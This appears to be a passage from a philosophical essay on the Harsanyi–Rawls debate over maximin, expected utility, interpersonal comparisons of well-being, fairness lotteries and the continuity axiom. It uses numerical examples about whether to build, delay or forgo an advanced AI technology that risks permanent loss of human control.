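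Two policies can give each person the same chance of survival even though only one of them could cause human extinction. For example, one might have an even chance of killing everyone or no one, while the other is certain to kill a random half of the population. If people care only about their own survival, the theorem has the uncomfortable implication that these policies are equally good. Ranking the first policy lower requires either counting something besides these people's interests, such as the loss of later generations, or rejecting one of the theorem's assumptions.

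### The traveller who must refuse to fly

Harsanyi's derivations assume that people maximise expected utility, without showing that they should. In his 1975 article, he argues that they should, partly by attacking maximin. He imagines someone in New York who is offered a tedious, badly paid job in the city and an excellent job in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying there. The worst outcome of taking it is death in a plane crash, while the worst outcome of staying is a poor job. Maximin therefore requires the person to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is.

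If death has a utility of 0, the poor job 90 and the good job 100, the traveller maximises expected utility by flying as long as the chance of a crash is below 10 per cent. Even if the poor job had a utility of 99.9, flying would be better at any chance below one in a thousand. Harsanyi adds that people who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He thinks maximin's basic fault is that it violates continuity, since a possible misfortune can determine what a person does no matter how small its probability becomes.

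Harsanyi assumes that the traveller has no chance of dying soon in New York. If we drop that assumption, both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. A version of the rule that broke ties by the next-worst outcome would select Chicago. The example therefore shows that maximin forbids a sensible risk only when the alternative is perfectly safe.

Rawls's main answer to such examples is that everyday gambles do not meet his conditions for using maximin. The traveller can consult airlines' safety records, which give a sound basis for estimating the probability of a crash. Maximin also requires that people care little about gains above the minimum, but someone who badly wants the job in Chicago cares about doing better than the job in New York. The traveller could hardly accept death, but Rawls does not recommend maximin on that ground alone.

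Harsanyi thinks maximin's failures in everyday decisions are reason enough to reject it in the original position too. We imagine the original position to find out what rational people would choose, and he thinks rational people need a rule that consistently leads to reasonable decisions under uncertainty. When maximin does lead to a reasonable choice, he says, that choice has the highest expected utility, or close to it.

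The example depends heavily on the safety records. Suppose instead that the only available plane is a prototype by an unknown builder and has never flown. Many people would stay in New York, and nobody would think them irrational. According to *Maximin Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, Rawls and his defenders argue that aversion to uncertainty is a much weaker assumption than aversion to risk, and so easier to defend. A traveller who refuses the prototype but happily boards a scheduled flight is averse to uncertainty but not very averse to risk.

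An expected utility maximiser can also refuse the prototype if they give a crash a high enough probability. So the case shows that maximin can be reasonable when evidence is missing, but not that it is the better rule. The difficulty for Rawls is that evidence accumulates gradually. The traveller knows a little about the prototype after ten safe flights and a lot after ten thousand. At some point they should start using probabilities, but no particular flight would be a sensible place to start.

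Harsanyi's other examples concern the difference principle. In one, two patients have pneumonia and a doctor has enough of an antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Under the difference principle, the drug should go to the patient with cancer, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thinks it is common sense to give it to the other. Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin, in the sense of the difference principle, is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not apply to how doctors treat their patients.

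Harsanyi wrote his article in 1973, and in a later postscript he calls this defence "singularly inept". He says that a health service dividing its staff and money among several hundred thousand patients faces the same choice as the doctor, and asks at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change. This objection is fair if Rawls meant only that the difference principle applies to large groups. But Rawls designed it for the basic institutions of a society, which differ from a doctor's decision not only in the number of people involved but also because people cannot easily leave them and they affect people's whole lives.

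### Whether anyone can do without probabilities

Harsanyi also denies that a rational person can avoid using probabilities, because he shares the standard economic view that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Someone offered a choice between 100 dollars if a candidate wins an election and 100 dollars if the candidate loses would be irrational to refuse both, and their choice shows which outcome they consider at least as likely as the other. Harsanyi argues that followers of maximin likewise act as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one. If this leads to a foolish decision, they cannot defend it by saying that they never assigned a probability.

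However, followers of maximin can make choices that no probability explains. Suppose a street trader can sell umbrellas, for a utility of 100 if it rains and 0 if it does not; sell ice cream, for 0 if it rains and 100 if it does not; or work indoors, for 40 in any weather. Maximin selects the indoor work. But whatever the chance of rain, either umbrellas or ice cream has an expected utility of at least 50, so no probability of rain would lead an expected utility maximiser to work indoors. Maximin is therefore a real alternative to using probabilities, and Harsanyi is wrong to describe it as a way of using bad ones. He could still object that it is irrational to turn down 50 for 40, but the trader can only be sure of an expected 50 by knowing which product to sell, or by tossing a coin to decide.

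### Equal chances for people and equal chances for states

Harsanyi gives two justifications for assuming an equal chance of being each person. The first is the principle of insufficient reason, associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres 2021) explains this as the principle that people with no other information should give all possible states of affairs the same probability. The second is moral. Harsanyi says in a footnote that equal chances can simply express the principle that basic moral judgements must give everyone's interests the same weight at the outset. Rawls agrees that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties had to use probabilities in complete ignorance, but he objects to their using any probabilities that do not rest on evidence.

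The moral justification avoids this objection because it uses the fraction 1/n to count people equally, without claiming that anybody ever had a 1/n chance of being somebody else. Rawls had defended caution by appealing to descendants, but Harsanyi thinks that counting people equally makes the choice easier to justify to them. If people in the original position had followed maximin, he says, all their descendants except the worst-off could complain that their ancestors had given too much priority to one person's interests.

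The moral justification also explains why the observer should count people and not groups. In the earlier example of ten people, an equal chance of being each person favours the unequal arrangement, by 91 to 60. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Rawls's parties expect to take the place of representatives of social classes, not of individuals. If the nine people with a utility of 100 form one class and the person with 10 forms another, an equal chance of belonging to either class favours equality, by 60 to 55. The principle that everyone's interests count equally requires dividing society into ten people rather than two classes, whereas ignorance alone is compatible with either division.

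States of the world have no interests, so this moral principle cannot justify giving them equal chances. That leaves the principle of insufficient reason, whose results depend on how the chooser divides up the possibilities. In the technology example, splitting state 3 into three kinds of lost control made forgoing better than delay. Dividing state 1 can change the result again. Suppose any one of ten safety methods might turn out to be what keeps the system under control, and the chooser counts each as a separate state.

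| Equally likely states | Build now | Delay | Forgo | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 33.3 | 60 | 40 | Delay |
| Five, with state 3 in three parts | 20 | 36 | 40 | Forgo |
| Twelve, with state 1 in ten parts | 83.3 | 82.5 | 40 | Build now |

So the principle can recommend any of the three options, depending on whether the chooser describes success or failure in more detail. The six faces of a die are physically alike, which gives people a reason to treat them as equally probable. There is no similar reason to think that a sudden takeover by machines is exactly as likely as a deliberate handover of control, or that either is as likely as the success of a particular safety method.

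This fault comes from counting possibilities as a substitute for evidence about them, not from expected utility itself. Someone who has evidence for giving state 3 a probability of 0.05 can divide it into parts with probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and delay will still have an expected utility of 85.5. Maximin is also unaffected, because dividing a state into parts with the same outcomes does not change the worst outcome.

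Harsanyi does not have to do this, since his theory allows people to use any consistent set of probabilities for the states. But then his argument provides only a way to combine different people's interests.

### A technical dispute or a moral one

Peres treats the debate as a choice between two rules for making decisions without known probabilities. Harsanyi follows Laplace, and Rawls follows the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed maximin. People who accept Laplace's principle use it to form beliefs and can then maximise expected utility, while maximin guides their choice without changing their beliefs.

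For some social decisions under great uncertainty, Peres prefers maximin on practical grounds. It requires less information, because people need only identify the worst outcomes and find the option that avoids them. People with different moral views can therefore agree on it more easily. Peres also thinks maximin is easier to justify to those who lose. Under Harsanyi's principle, fortunate people could tell the unfortunate only that they had all started with the same chances, and that one group's happiness made up for the other's misery. Some people who decide on behalf of others already follow similar rules. Accountants, for example, traditionally record an asset of uncertain value at its lowest estimate.

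Harsanyi accepts part of this, recommending maximin as an approximation in studies of taxation and income distribution, where it saves economists from comparing people's utilities in detail. Peres does not claim that maximin is a good rule for individual decisions or for social decisions with clear boundaries, and he sets aside the interests of future generations. Peres's argument from simplicity also works only if people agree on which options could lead to the worst outcome, and people disagree about this in the case of advanced AI.

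Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals rather than technical points of decision theory, and that each designed a choice behind the veil to represent his own ideal. Rawls excludes probabilities to model impartiality between separate, autonomous people who cooperate on terms of reciprocity. Harsanyi's ideal is an impersonal concern for everyone's interests taken together, which he models with equal probabilities. On this reading, one cannot use decision theory to show which of them is right, because one must choose a moral ideal before knowing which decision rule represents it.

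The example of the two patients supports Moehler. The doctor knows exactly what the drug would do for each of them, so Harsanyi's objection to the difference principle there does not depend on uncertainty. No rule for choosing under uncertainty could settle his disagreement with Rawls about Immanuel Kant's demand that people treat one another as ends and not only as means. Rawls defends the difference principle by appealing to this demand, which he thinks a society violates if it sacrifices some people's interests because others would gain more. Harsanyi replies that using people as means involves using their bodies or abilities, and that refusing them a resource they never owned uses neither.

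Moehler's account is more convincing about the chances of being each person, where Harsanyi himself offers a moral justification. Peres's comparison of the two rules is more useful when the uncertainty is about the state of the world. A person can therefore agree with Harsanyi about people and with Rawls about states. In the example of the ill woman and the young man, someone who averages over the two people but applies maximin to the states would forgo the technology, as in the original example. Someone who considers only the worse-off person but uses the probabilities of the states would build it now, because that person's expected utility is 80 from building now, 77.9 from delaying and 30 from forgoing it. With these numbers, giving priority to the worst-off favours the option most likely to end human control, because the ill woman has the most to lose by waiting.

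## Broome's objections to Harsanyi's argument

Harsanyi's average depends on how the observer compares one person's life with another's. In the village example, the library had the higher average because the observer counted a change from worst to best three times as much for Bob as for Ann. An observer who used other multipliers might choose the swimming pool. Harsanyi thinks observers who knew enough psychology would all use the same multipliers, but the philosopher and economist John Broome thinks they might still differ, however much they knew.

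Broome objects to the attempt to derive comparisons of different people's well-being from preferences alone, though he has no doubt that such comparisons are possible. Many economists held that an option is better for a person exactly when that person prefers it, and that preferences are the only evidence of anyone's well-being. Most of them concluded that nobody can compare different people's well-being, since each person's preferences are about their own life. Extended preferences seemed to make comparison possible, because an observer can prefer being Ann with a pool to being Bob with a library. But if another observer has the opposite preference, neither preference shows who is better off.

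### A cause is not an object

Harsanyi argues that observers would agree. He starts from the claim that anyone with Bob's biology and life history would have Bob's preferences. He then has the observer compare having a pool, plus all the causes of Ann's love of swimming, to having a library, plus all the causes of Bob's love of books. Since the comparison now includes whatever made people's preferences differ, he concludes that observers have nothing left to disagree about.

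Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what a person's preferences are about with what produces them. He illustrates the mistake with someone whose taste for comfort over excitement depends on age. If c is the amount of comfort, e the amount of excitement and t the person's age, their utility is

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Changes in U with age do not show whether the person likes getting older, because age is only a cause of their preferences, and the objects of those preferences are comfort and excitement. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, for example, U rises from 3.81 at age 30 to 3.93 at age 60. Multiplying U by 100/t gives a formula that ranks every combination of comfort and excitement at any given age exactly as U does, but its value falls from 12.70 to 6.55 over the same thirty years.

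The same distinction applies to observers. Let U(L; k) be the utility that an observer shaped by causes k gives to a complete life L, which includes the causes that shape the person living it. If the same psychological laws govern everyone, U is the same function for everyone. But U gives a separate ranking of lives for each value of k, and Harsanyi needs a single ranking. The observer only imagines the causes in L, so the observer's ranking still depends on k.

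Broome's own example compares an academic's life with a financial adviser's. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Observer | Academic's life | Adviser's life |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 70 | 50 |
| Financial adviser | 40 | 80 |

Both observers may know everything about both lives. The academic knows that if he were a financial adviser, he would not value knowledge as he does now. He still prefers the academic's life, because he values knowledge now and an academic has at least a slight chance of adding to it.

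One might try to get rid of k by giving each life the score that the person living it would give, but comparisons would then depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The academic's life gets 70 and the adviser's 80, so the adviser seems better off. Doubling all the academic's scores leaves his preferences unchanged but raises his life to 140, so he now seems better off. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed treating whatever makes two people's preferences differ as part of what those preferences are about. He thought the preferences must then be identical. Broome calls this a fantasy, because people cannot escape their own values when they think about lives in which they would have different ones.

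### Different values without a mistake

Broome finds another argument in Harsanyi's work, mixed in with this one. If an observer took on every one of Bob's characteristics, nothing of the observer's own personality would be left. Being Bob would therefore be exactly as good for the observer as Bob's life is for Bob, and this is the same for every observer. If people also prefer whatever would be better for them, all observers must have the same extended preferences.

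Broome accepts all of this except the premise that people prefer what would be better for them. Some philosophers think the premise is true because a person's good consists in getting what they prefer, but an observer's preference can hardly make Ann's life better than Bob's. The premise might instead be true because people are good judges of what is better for them, but then it holds only for rational and well-informed preferences. Broome doubts that even rational and well-informed people would always have the same preferences. The academic values knowledge and the adviser values opulence, and neither seems irrational, ignorant or mistaken. Lives contain goods of different kinds, and he knows of no objective scale that ranks every amount of one against every amount of another, though he is sure that some lives are objectively better than others.

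A hedonist could reply that pleasure is the only good and that every life contains a definite amount of it, but this compares lives by their pleasure and not by anyone's preferences. Broome makes a more general version of this point in "Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?", his chapter in Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008). If there is a true answer to whether a philosopher's life is better than an economist's, ideal observers might agree on it, but only because they recognised which life was better, not because their preferences made it better. If there is no true answer, they could know every truth and still disagree.

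When Harsanyi makes an actual comparison, he comes close to Broome's view. To compare what he would gain from a new car with what a friend would gain from a new sailing boat, he asks how much he would gain from the boat if he had his friend's hobby and skill. As Broome points out, Harsanyi estimates the benefits of his friend's life in order to form a preference about it, so the benefits cannot depend on that preference.

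The economist Ken Binmore offers a different reason to expect agreement. In his model, people copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations, and their comparisons of well-being converge. They end up attributing stronger preferences to people with more bargaining power, so that a powerful person's wish for a sunny day counts for more than a weak person's. Broome objects that even if the model correctly predicts what people will come to believe about well-being, it gives them no reason to hold those beliefs.

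### One average for each observer

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, works out what remains of Harsanyi's theorem if observers disagree. He shows that Harsanyi needs a premise that his formal account leaves out, namely that all observers have the same extended preferences. Without it, each observer o still maximises an average, but the utilities in it depend on the observer:

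Wₒ(A) = [Vₒ(A, 1) + … + Vₒ(A, n)] / n.

Suppose a second observer considers the village and counts a change from worst to best three times as much for Ann as for Bob.

| Option | First observer's values for Ann and Bob | Average | Second observer's values for Ann and Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 80 and 10 | 45 | 80 and 40 | 60 |
| Library | 60 and 70 | 65 | 20 and 60 | 40 |
| Small version of both | 74 and 34 | 54 | 62 and 48 | 55 |

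Both observers respect all of Ann's and Bob's preferences among gambles, and both give themselves an equal chance of being either person. They satisfy every axiom in Harsanyi's derivation, but one would build the library and the other the pool.

Mongin reaches this conclusion by a different argument from Broome's. He allows that observers who knew the laws of psychology might all agree in predicting how far a situation would satisfy a given person, but he distinguishes these predictions from preferences. In his version of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich, anxious banker would rather be a poor, light-hearted shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be the banker, even though they may agree completely about what each life is like.

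The economist P. K. Pattanaik suggested treating the observers' moral verdicts as a new set of preferences and using Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to combine them. On a simple average of the two observers' figures, the small version of both would score highest, at 54.5, against 52.5 for each of the others. But averaging assumes that the two observers' scales are comparable, which is the original problem. Mongin adds that the aggregation theorem fails if the observers also disagree about probabilities.

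He also questions the equal chances. If they reflect only the observer's ignorance, different observers could reasonably give themselves different probabilities of being each person, and some people would then count for more than others. Harsanyi can answer that equal chances reflect equal concern for everyone. Mongin does not object to equal concern, but he thinks that assuming it at the start takes for granted the equal weights the theorem was supposed to justify.

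In the technology example, observers who disagree may give different advice about delay. Delay lowers the ill woman's expected utility by 2.1 and raises the young man's by 13.1, so an observer recommends building now if they give her utility more than about 6.2 times as much weight as his. But no observer recommends forgoing the technology, because both people have higher expected utility under either of the other options.

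### Whether utility measures how good a life is

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark question Harsanyi's use of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which represents a person's preferences among gambles, as a measure of how well that person's life goes. Broome calls this the standard objection to Harsanyi. The problem arises even when only one person's life is considered.

Suppose someone finds life B exactly as good as a gamble with a one-third chance of a better life A and a two-thirds chance of a worse life C. On their utility scale, the step from B to A is then twice as large as the step from C to B. The objection is that this ratio may reflect their attitude to risk rather than the size of the benefits.

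Suppose that a person's well-being is u²/100, where u is their utility. In the original technology example, a successful delay would then give 81 units of well-being instead of 90, and forgoing would give 16 instead of 40. Expected well-being would be 80 for building now and about 77 for delay, although delay has the higher expected utility. Someone who chose to delay would accept less expected well-being in return for less risk.

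Adding up utilities would then differ from adding up well-being. An increase in well-being from 0 to 25 raises utility by 50, and so does an increase from 25 to 100. Harsanyi's sum would therefore count a gain of 25 units of well-being for someone at 0 as much as a gain of 75 units for someone at 25. A utilitarian would not welcome this priority for the worse off, though many people would.

Sen accepts that if individual and social choices satisfy the axioms, social value is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. He denies that anybody has to use those numbers when talking about welfare. Weymark's version, as Mongin sets it out, is more formal. Harsanyi's axioms are about preferences, and other numbers can represent the same preferences among outcomes. Let vᵢ = fᵢ(uᵢ), where fᵢ is an increasing function whose graph is curved. The observer's ranking is then

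W = [f₁⁻¹(v₁) + … + fₙ⁻¹(vₙ)] / n,

which is no longer a simple average of the v's. Nothing in the axioms shows that the u's measure well-being and the v's do not.

Broome is not convinced by this objection. He thinks people have no clear idea how much better one life is than another until they construct a measure, and gambles offer a natural way to construct one. Two chances of a loss can balance one chance of a gain, much as two one-pound weights balance a two-pound weight.

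The philosopher Hilary Greaves develops a similar defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She imagines people moving cubic boxes and asking whether a box "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. She tentatively concludes that earlier utilitarians were similarly vague about the units of well-being, and that Harsanyi reasonably made the idea precise. A rival measure might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or use a quantity in the brain that tracks happiness. But Greaves sees no reason to expect such a measure to match how much a change matters to a life. The scale based on gambles is connected to how much a change matters because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for the person's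 sake.

This defence will not persuade someone who, like Sen, claims to know by introspection how large different gains in welfare are. But the dispute matters less for choosing an option than it first appears, because the observer's preferences among gambles already fix the ranking of options, whatever we call the numbers that represent them. Sen and Weymark's objection challenges Harsanyi's claim that this ranking is utilitarian, and Greaves regards the disagreement as one about the meaning of words. She also concedes that Harsanyi's theorems support only a weighted sum of well-being, in which some people may count for more than others.

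### When people disagree about probabilities

Broome's own objection to the aggregation theorem is about probabilities. The theorem requires the social ranking to follow people's unanimous preferences about gambles and to obey the expected-utility axioms. The social ranking can do both if everyone accepts the same probabilities. But many events, such as Scotland leaving the United Kingdom, have no objective probability, and reasonable people disagree about how likely they are.

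For example, suppose two rivals are deciding whether to race to build a technology. If they race, the winner will have a utility of 100 and the loser 0. If they do not, each will have 60. If each is 90 per cent sure of winning, each expects 90 from racing, so both prefer to race. But their average utility will then be 50 whoever wins, so they unanimously prefer an option that has a lower average in every possible state.

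Broome concludes that unanimous preferences about gambles do not determine which gamble is better. He thinks that in a preference-based theory, people's preferences can still be decisive about complete histories of the world, which contain no uncertainty. Greaves reports that the economists Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont defend a similar division, arguing that people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts. Harsanyi's observer avoids the contradiction by applying one set of probabilities to everyone, and so overrules at least one of the rivals.

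In his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, Broome says that Harsanyi's methods may still justify adding people's good together if suitably reinterpreted, an idea he had developed in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Greaves suggests one such reinterpretation, in which each individual ranking in the theorem describes what is better for a person, whether or not that person prefers it. Comparisons between people must then come from a theory of what makes lives good. Broome sets aside cases in which a choice affects who will exist.

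### Fairness and the coin toss

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob. Either patient would have a utility of 100 with the kidney and 0 without it. The hospital can give the kidney to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being either patient, expects a utility of 50 either way and is therefore indifferent. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair-minded person might prefer the coin toss because it gives both patients a chance.

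Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, report Harsanyi's reply. He doubted that lotteries promote fairness, and said that in any case the "great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being Ann. But this reply fits poorly with his moral reason for assuming equal chances. If the fraction 1/n is only a way of counting people equally, there was no lottery, and Bob never had a chance of getting the kidney.

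Grant and colleagues therefore distinguish accidents of birth, the imaginary chances of being each person, from life chances, the real risks that people face. They keep the axiom of independence for each kind of chance separately, but do not require the observer to treat the two kinds alike. Provided that no option is worse than another for everybody, the observer then ranks options by

W = z₁φ₁(U₁) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ),

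where zᵢ is the observer's chance of being person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility, and φᵢ is an increasing function. If every φᵢ is a straight line, this reduces to Harsanyi's rule, with weights that need not be equal. Grant and colleagues prove that the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth exactly when every φᵢ is concave, meaning that a further gain in someone's expected utility counts for less the higher it already is.

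For example, let φ(U) be 10√U for both patients. Giving the kidney to Ann has a value of 50, the average of 100 and 0. The coin toss gives each patient an expected utility of 50, and φ(50) is about 71, so the observer prefers the toss.

The functions can also differ from person to person, so the observer can take account of who bears a risk. Suppose Ann does not mind uncertainty and Bob hates it. The observer may be indifferent between being Ann or Bob with the kidney, and between being Ann or Bob without it, and still prefer to face the toss as Ann. Harsanyi's rule does not allow this. Concern about risk can count against lotteries too. If everyone hated living with uncertainty, an observer who minded it less might prefer a society in which birth had already settled who got what.

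Broome keeps the ordinary axioms and changes the description of the outcomes. According to Grant and colleagues, he counts how people allocate a good as part of the outcome. Bob going without a kidney after a fair toss is then a different outcome from Bob going without because the hospital favoured Ann. If the unfairness lowers Bob's utility from 0 to −20, giving the kidney directly to Ann yields an average utility of 40, while the toss still yields 50. This fits the common thought that favouritism wrongs Bob in a way that bad luck does not. But the approach needs some limit on what can count as part of an outcome. If any difference could count, someone could redescribe almost any pattern of choices to fit the axioms, and expected utility theory would rule out very little.

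In the technology example, neither approach supports forgoing. Under the rule of Grant and colleagues, forgoing comes last whatever increasing functions the observer uses, because it gives both the ill woman and the young man lower expected utilities. If the observer uses 10√U for both, delay scores about 92 and building now about 89. Broome's approach could change the result only if the way people lost or kept control was itself unfair, and it would still multiply that unfairness by its probability.

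### Expected good without Harsanyi's observer

Broome's objections don't settle how to choose when the state of the world is uncertain, but he defends expected-utility reasoning there, though with reservations. In his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, he says that maximising expected good looks implausible at first because it makes people neutral about risks to what is good, when a safer act with slightly less expected good might seem better. He therefore prefers to say that people should choose the act with the best prospect, meaning the best set of possible outcomes and their chances, which leaves room for different theories of what makes a prospect good.

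But he also doubts that the objection to risk neutrality succeeds, for the same reason that he rejects the standard objection to Harsanyi. We can say that someone takes too many risks with their own good only if we can measure that good independently of their attitude to risk, and he doubts that we can. If a cautious person's preferences among gambles determine the measure, it already reflects their caution, as it did for the person who set the utility of forgoing advanced AI at 88. On Broome's account, it is reasonable to say that this person maximises their expected good by forgoing it.

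The difficulty of comparing people's lives does little to support maximin either, because maximin also requires comparisons to identify the worst-off person. If the academic and the adviser cannot agree on whose life is better, they cannot agree on which of them is worse off. Rawls avoids this problem by comparing people's shares of what he calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, rather than how well their lives go.

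If everyone would lose control together, we can see that the outcome is terrible without identifying the worst-off person. But maximin then recommends forgoing over delay, even though delay gives both the ill woman and the young man higher expected utility. To justify overriding both of them, defenders of maximin must show that the probabilities used to calculate those utilities are worthless, or that no probability of success could compensate for such a loss.

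## What permanence adds to a loss

Someone who thinks no probability of success could compensate for losing control will probably point out that the loss would be permanent. Permanence can make a loss worse in several ways, and expected utility can account for most of them. A loss that lasts longer is larger, and an irreversible choice stops people from using what they learn later. Permanence is a problem for expected utility only if it means that no gain could justify any chance of the loss.

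### A longer loss is a larger one

In the three-option example, losing control had a utility of 0, a successful delay 90 and forgoing the technology 40. Suppose that losing control instead has a utility of −L and the other numbers stay the same. If p is the probability of losing control despite the delay, delay has an expected utility of 90(1 − p) − Lp, which equals 40 when

p = 50/(90 + L).

If L is 0, this limit is about 56 per cent, as before. It falls to 4.6 per cent if L is 1,000, and to 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000, if L is 1,000,000.

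Duration alone could produce numbers like these. If humanity loses 10 units for each year without control, it loses 1,000 over a century and 1,000,000 over a hundred thousand years. Even an endless loss can have a finite total if later years count for less. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, losing 10 units every year for ever adds up to about 1,000. Many philosophers object to discounting the well-being of later people, but even without discounting, the total is finite if humanity's future is finite.

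Someone who would refuse to delay even at a one-in-a-million chance of losing control must set L above about 50 million. Expected utility can represent that much caution and more, as long as the person would accept some nonzero chance of losing control. But someone who has already included permanence in L cannot use it again as a reason to switch to maximin.

A very large L makes it harder to tell whether the probability is above or below the limit, because people then have to distinguish one chance in 10,000 from one in 100,000.

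### Losing the chance to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that irreversibility can favour waiting even for people who do not mind risk. If a developer builds on a wild valley, nobody can restore it when people later find out how much they valued it. Leaving the valley alone lets people decide later, when they know more. The extra value of being able to do so is called option value.

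Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Building it now yields 100 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so the expected utility is 50. Forgoing it yields 40. Waiting lowers utility by 10 but reveals whether the technology is safe, so people can then build it if it is safe and forgo it otherwise. They end up with 90 or 30, which gives waiting the highest expected utility, 60. Under maximin, people would forgo the technology now, because the worst outcome is then 40, compared with 30 for waiting.

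Waiting is better here because the loss of control is irreversible. If people who had built an unsafe system could switch it off and return to a utility of 40, building now would have an expected utility of 70. They could then learn by building, without losing 10 by waiting. Forgoing the technology for good gives up the chance of finding out that it is safe. Option value therefore counts against a permanent ban as well as against building now.

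The argument also depends on how much people learn by waiting. Suppose they gain only a test that is right with probability r, and they build if the system passes. The expected utility of waiting is then 50r + 10, which is higher than 50 only if the test is right more than 80 per cent of the time. With a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 55, but people still have a 5 per cent chance of building an unsafe system. If they can learn only from working systems, they learn nothing by waiting and would do better to run small, reversible trials.

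### Priority without limit

Avoiding a loss has lexical priority if the chooser first picks out the options with the lowest chance of the loss and considers everything else only to break ties. This rule violates the continuity axiom.

By that axiom, some gamble between a good outcome A and a terrible outcome C is exactly as good as a middling outcome B. For an expected utility maximiser, the probability of A in that gamble is

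p = [u(B) − u(C)] / [u(A) − u(C)].

Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, considers a case in which B is a fantastic future for society, A is the same future with one person living an extra minute of happy life, and C is an existential catastrophe. The continuity axiom implies that some chance of the catastrophe is worth accepting for the extra minute. This is less outrageous than it sounds, because the chance may be extremely small. If B has a utility of 90, the minute adds a millionth of a unit and the catastrophe has a utility of −1,000,000, the acceptable chance is about one in a trillion. Bostrom once proposed a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. It would forbid even that chance, and Stefánsson notes that it violates continuity.

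Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that this axiom is central to the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi. Most people had considered it innocuous. The philosopher Mathias Risse, for example, thought it might be controversial only when someone weighs eternal salvation or damnation against earthly goods.

Defenders of Rawls usually reply to Harsanyi that the parties in the original position have no probabilities to use. *Uncertainty behind the Veil of Ignorance*, by Kurtulmus, quotes Derek Parfit's objection that people with an equal chance of being anyone would be just as impartial as people who knew no probabilities. Hiding the probabilities then looks like a way of getting the result Rawls wanted. Daskal also finds the reply inadequate, and thinks that a follower of Rawls should reject the continuity axiom instead.

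In the earlier example of ten people, one arrangement gives nine of them 100 and the tenth 10, and the other gives everybody 60. Suppose that anyone below 20 lacks basic liberties, and that no gain above that line can make up for any chance of falling below it. Only the first arrangement carries such a chance, which is one in ten. The parties should therefore choose the second, even though they know all the probabilities and the second has a lower average.

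This argument does not use maximin, which, as Daskal points out, Rawls came to regard as inessential. It also does not depend on whether people care about gains above the guaranteed minimum, since no gain could be large enough. Daskal suspects that Rawls conflated two arguments. One depends on denying continuity. The other is that the possible gains are small and the possible losses large, which is a reason for caution that an expected utility maximiser can accept.

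Daskal concludes that denying continuity does not justify the difference principle, though it may support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberties. Permanent loss of human control is more like losing liberty than having a lower income, so avoiding it is among the more promising candidates for lexical priority.

### Small risks and crowded budgets

After crossing a street, a pedestrian notices that she dropped a £5 note on the other side. If she goes back, she gains at most £5 and runs a slight risk that a car will kill her. Most people would go back. Daskal applies a similar test to the philosopher Dale Dorsey's claim that relieving a mild headache cannot compare in value with a project such as becoming a philosopher or a trombone player. Daskal agrees that one should put up with the headache if a painkiller might ruin the project. But he thinks that taking the pill makes sense once the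 risk is slim enough, and that people who take ibuprofen seem to agree.

Stefánsson replies that people's willingness to take such risks does not show that refusing them would be irrational, and that the danger may not occur to the people who take them. A defender of lexical priority could add that one person's death is not comparable to the loss of everyone's future.

A government could probably always slightly reduce the chance of permanently losing human control by moving another million pounds from hospitals to AI safety. If avoiding that loss had lexical priority, the government would have to keep moving money until more spending made no difference, or until closing hospitals began to increase the danger. Few people who say that nothing could compensate for losing control would accept this, which suggests that they mean only that the loss is enormous.

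There may still be good reasons to act as if avoiding a loss mattered more than anything else, a possibility that Daskal finds in the work of the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. An engineer who never skips a safety check to meet a deadline may make fewer disastrous mistakes than one who decides case by case. But the case for such a policy rests on its results, so an expected utility maximiser can adopt it too.

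### When every option carries some chance of the loss

With the original probabilities, the probability that people keep control is 0.80 if they build now, 0.95 if they delay and 1 if they forgo the technology. Lexical priority therefore selects forgoing, as maximin does. Unlike maximin, it also ranks delay above building now. This ranking does not depend on the exact probabilities, because delay preserves control in every state where building now does, and also in state 2.

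Now suppose that forgoing the system could also end in permanent loss of control, perhaps because someone else builds it in secret. The table compares the rules for different probabilities of this outcome, with the utility of losing control set at −1,000. Delay then has an expected utility of 35.5.

| Chance of loss after forgoing | Maximin | Lexical priority | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
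| 0 | Forgo | Forgo | Forgo (40) |
| 2% | All tie | Forgo | Delay (forgoing has 19.2) |
| 6% | All tie | Delay | Delay (forgoing has −22.4) |

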